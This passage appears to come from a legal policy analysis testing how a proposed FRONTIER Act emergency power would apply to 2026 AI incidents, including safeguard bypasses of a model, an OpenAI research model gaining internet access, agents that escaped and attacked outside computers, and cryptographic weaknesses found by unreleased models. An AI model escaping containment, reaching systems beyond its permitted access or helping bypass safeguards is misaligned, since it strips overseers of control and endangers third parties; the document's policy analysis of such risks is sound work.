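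The listed-event clause depends on when safeguards can be said to "have failed". Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which gets a few forbidden answers, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of abilities. No tester had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every narrow bypass, and argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

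Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument, but the argument is good. A clause that counted any bypass would let the Secretary halt any model they chose. Item (c) should therefore require a failure that restores most of the dangerous capability. The drafters would then have to define "most", and the rule would again be partly a standard.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company later said it had removed live internet access from frontier training.

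Internet access alone does not show a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on what the model did with the access, whether it reached anyone else's systems, and what it was capable of. If it only read a few web pages, there was probably no catastrophic risk. If it attacked outside computers as the July agents had, the Secretary's case would have been somewhat stronger than in July, because a second escape makes a third easier to foresee.

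The harm-before-repair clause would probably not apply while training was stopped. But the events before the pause are a reason to make developers prove that their repairs work. On 26 August, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. The September pause began 25 days later, so an official who had accepted the August measures as a repair would have been too trusting.

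Under the listed-event clause, the Secretary could have acted at once, just as in July. Because the clause does not require officials to make a forecast, it treats the two events alike, although one involved a break-in at another company and the other is known only to have involved limited access. An order might also have punished OpenAI for doing what most people would want it to do, unless the Secretary took the voluntary pause into account.

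### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain kinds of cryptography on which internet security depends. These weaknesses are not new, because they have existed for as long as the cryptography itself. The companies reported them to the US government and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

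The government issued two notices about the discoveries on 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

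The two readings of "imminent" make them easier to reconcile. A danger can be significant now even if nobody is likely to suffer from it soon. The statement that the threat is not immediate would hardly matter under the literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, but if the harm must be near, it would be almost enough to show that the definition is not met.

The Act would raise a more basic problem, because the danger lies outside a model's weights and filters. An order could stop the companies from using the unreleased models, but the weaknesses and the researchers' knowledge of them would remain. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are also not the only ones doing research, so someone else may find the same weaknesses.

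However, if either company sold a model that would find the weaknesses again for any customer who asked, the model would provide help with a cyber weapon that people could not get publicly. The Secretary could restrict the release to uses other than breaking codes and redact the algorithm's name from the published order.

Nobody outside a small group can judge the size of the risk, because the companies did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods. Outsiders do not know, for example, how much computing power an attack would need, which systems are vulnerable, or whether the models could find the weaknesses again without expert guidance.

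This case also shows that the harm-before-repair clause needs to specify whose repair counts. The developers cannot fix the condition that creates the risk, because that would mean replacing cryptography all over the world. If imminence depends on how long that replacement takes, a theft several years away could count as imminent. If it depends only on what the developers can do, such as adding filters before a release, there is no imminent risk at present. The second test seems better for a power that only affects developers.

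As far as the public record shows, none of the listed events has occurred, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape. Item (c) might apply if a developer's safety framework had a threshold for breaking cryptography. But a developer is unlikely to write a threshold for an ability it does not expect, and lists in general tend to miss dangers that their drafters did not foresee.

### Using a list as a presumption

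Congress could combine a list with a standard, so that each covers some of the other's gaps:

> If a listed event has occurred, the Secretary may presume that the risk is imminent and issue a provisional order lasting up to seven days. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that it has contained the model. In every other case, the Secretary must show that the harm could reasonably be expected before the developer can correct the danger.

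In the Hugging Face case, the Secretary could have acted as soon as an escape was discovered, without first estimating how much damage a swarm of agents might do. In September, OpenAI could have answered an order by showing that it had already stopped training and cut off the model's access. Neither Fable 5 nor the cryptographic weaknesses would have triggered the presumption, so the Secretary would have needed evidence of approaching harm.

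Seven days is arbitrary, but the period should be short because a presumption lets the government act on an event that may turn out to be trivial, and the developer bears the consequences until it can explain the event. After a week, officials should know enough to make a case under the ordinary test. The hardest question is whether uncertainty should count against the developer or the government if officials still cannot say what the model might do. Congress would have to answer that in the statute.
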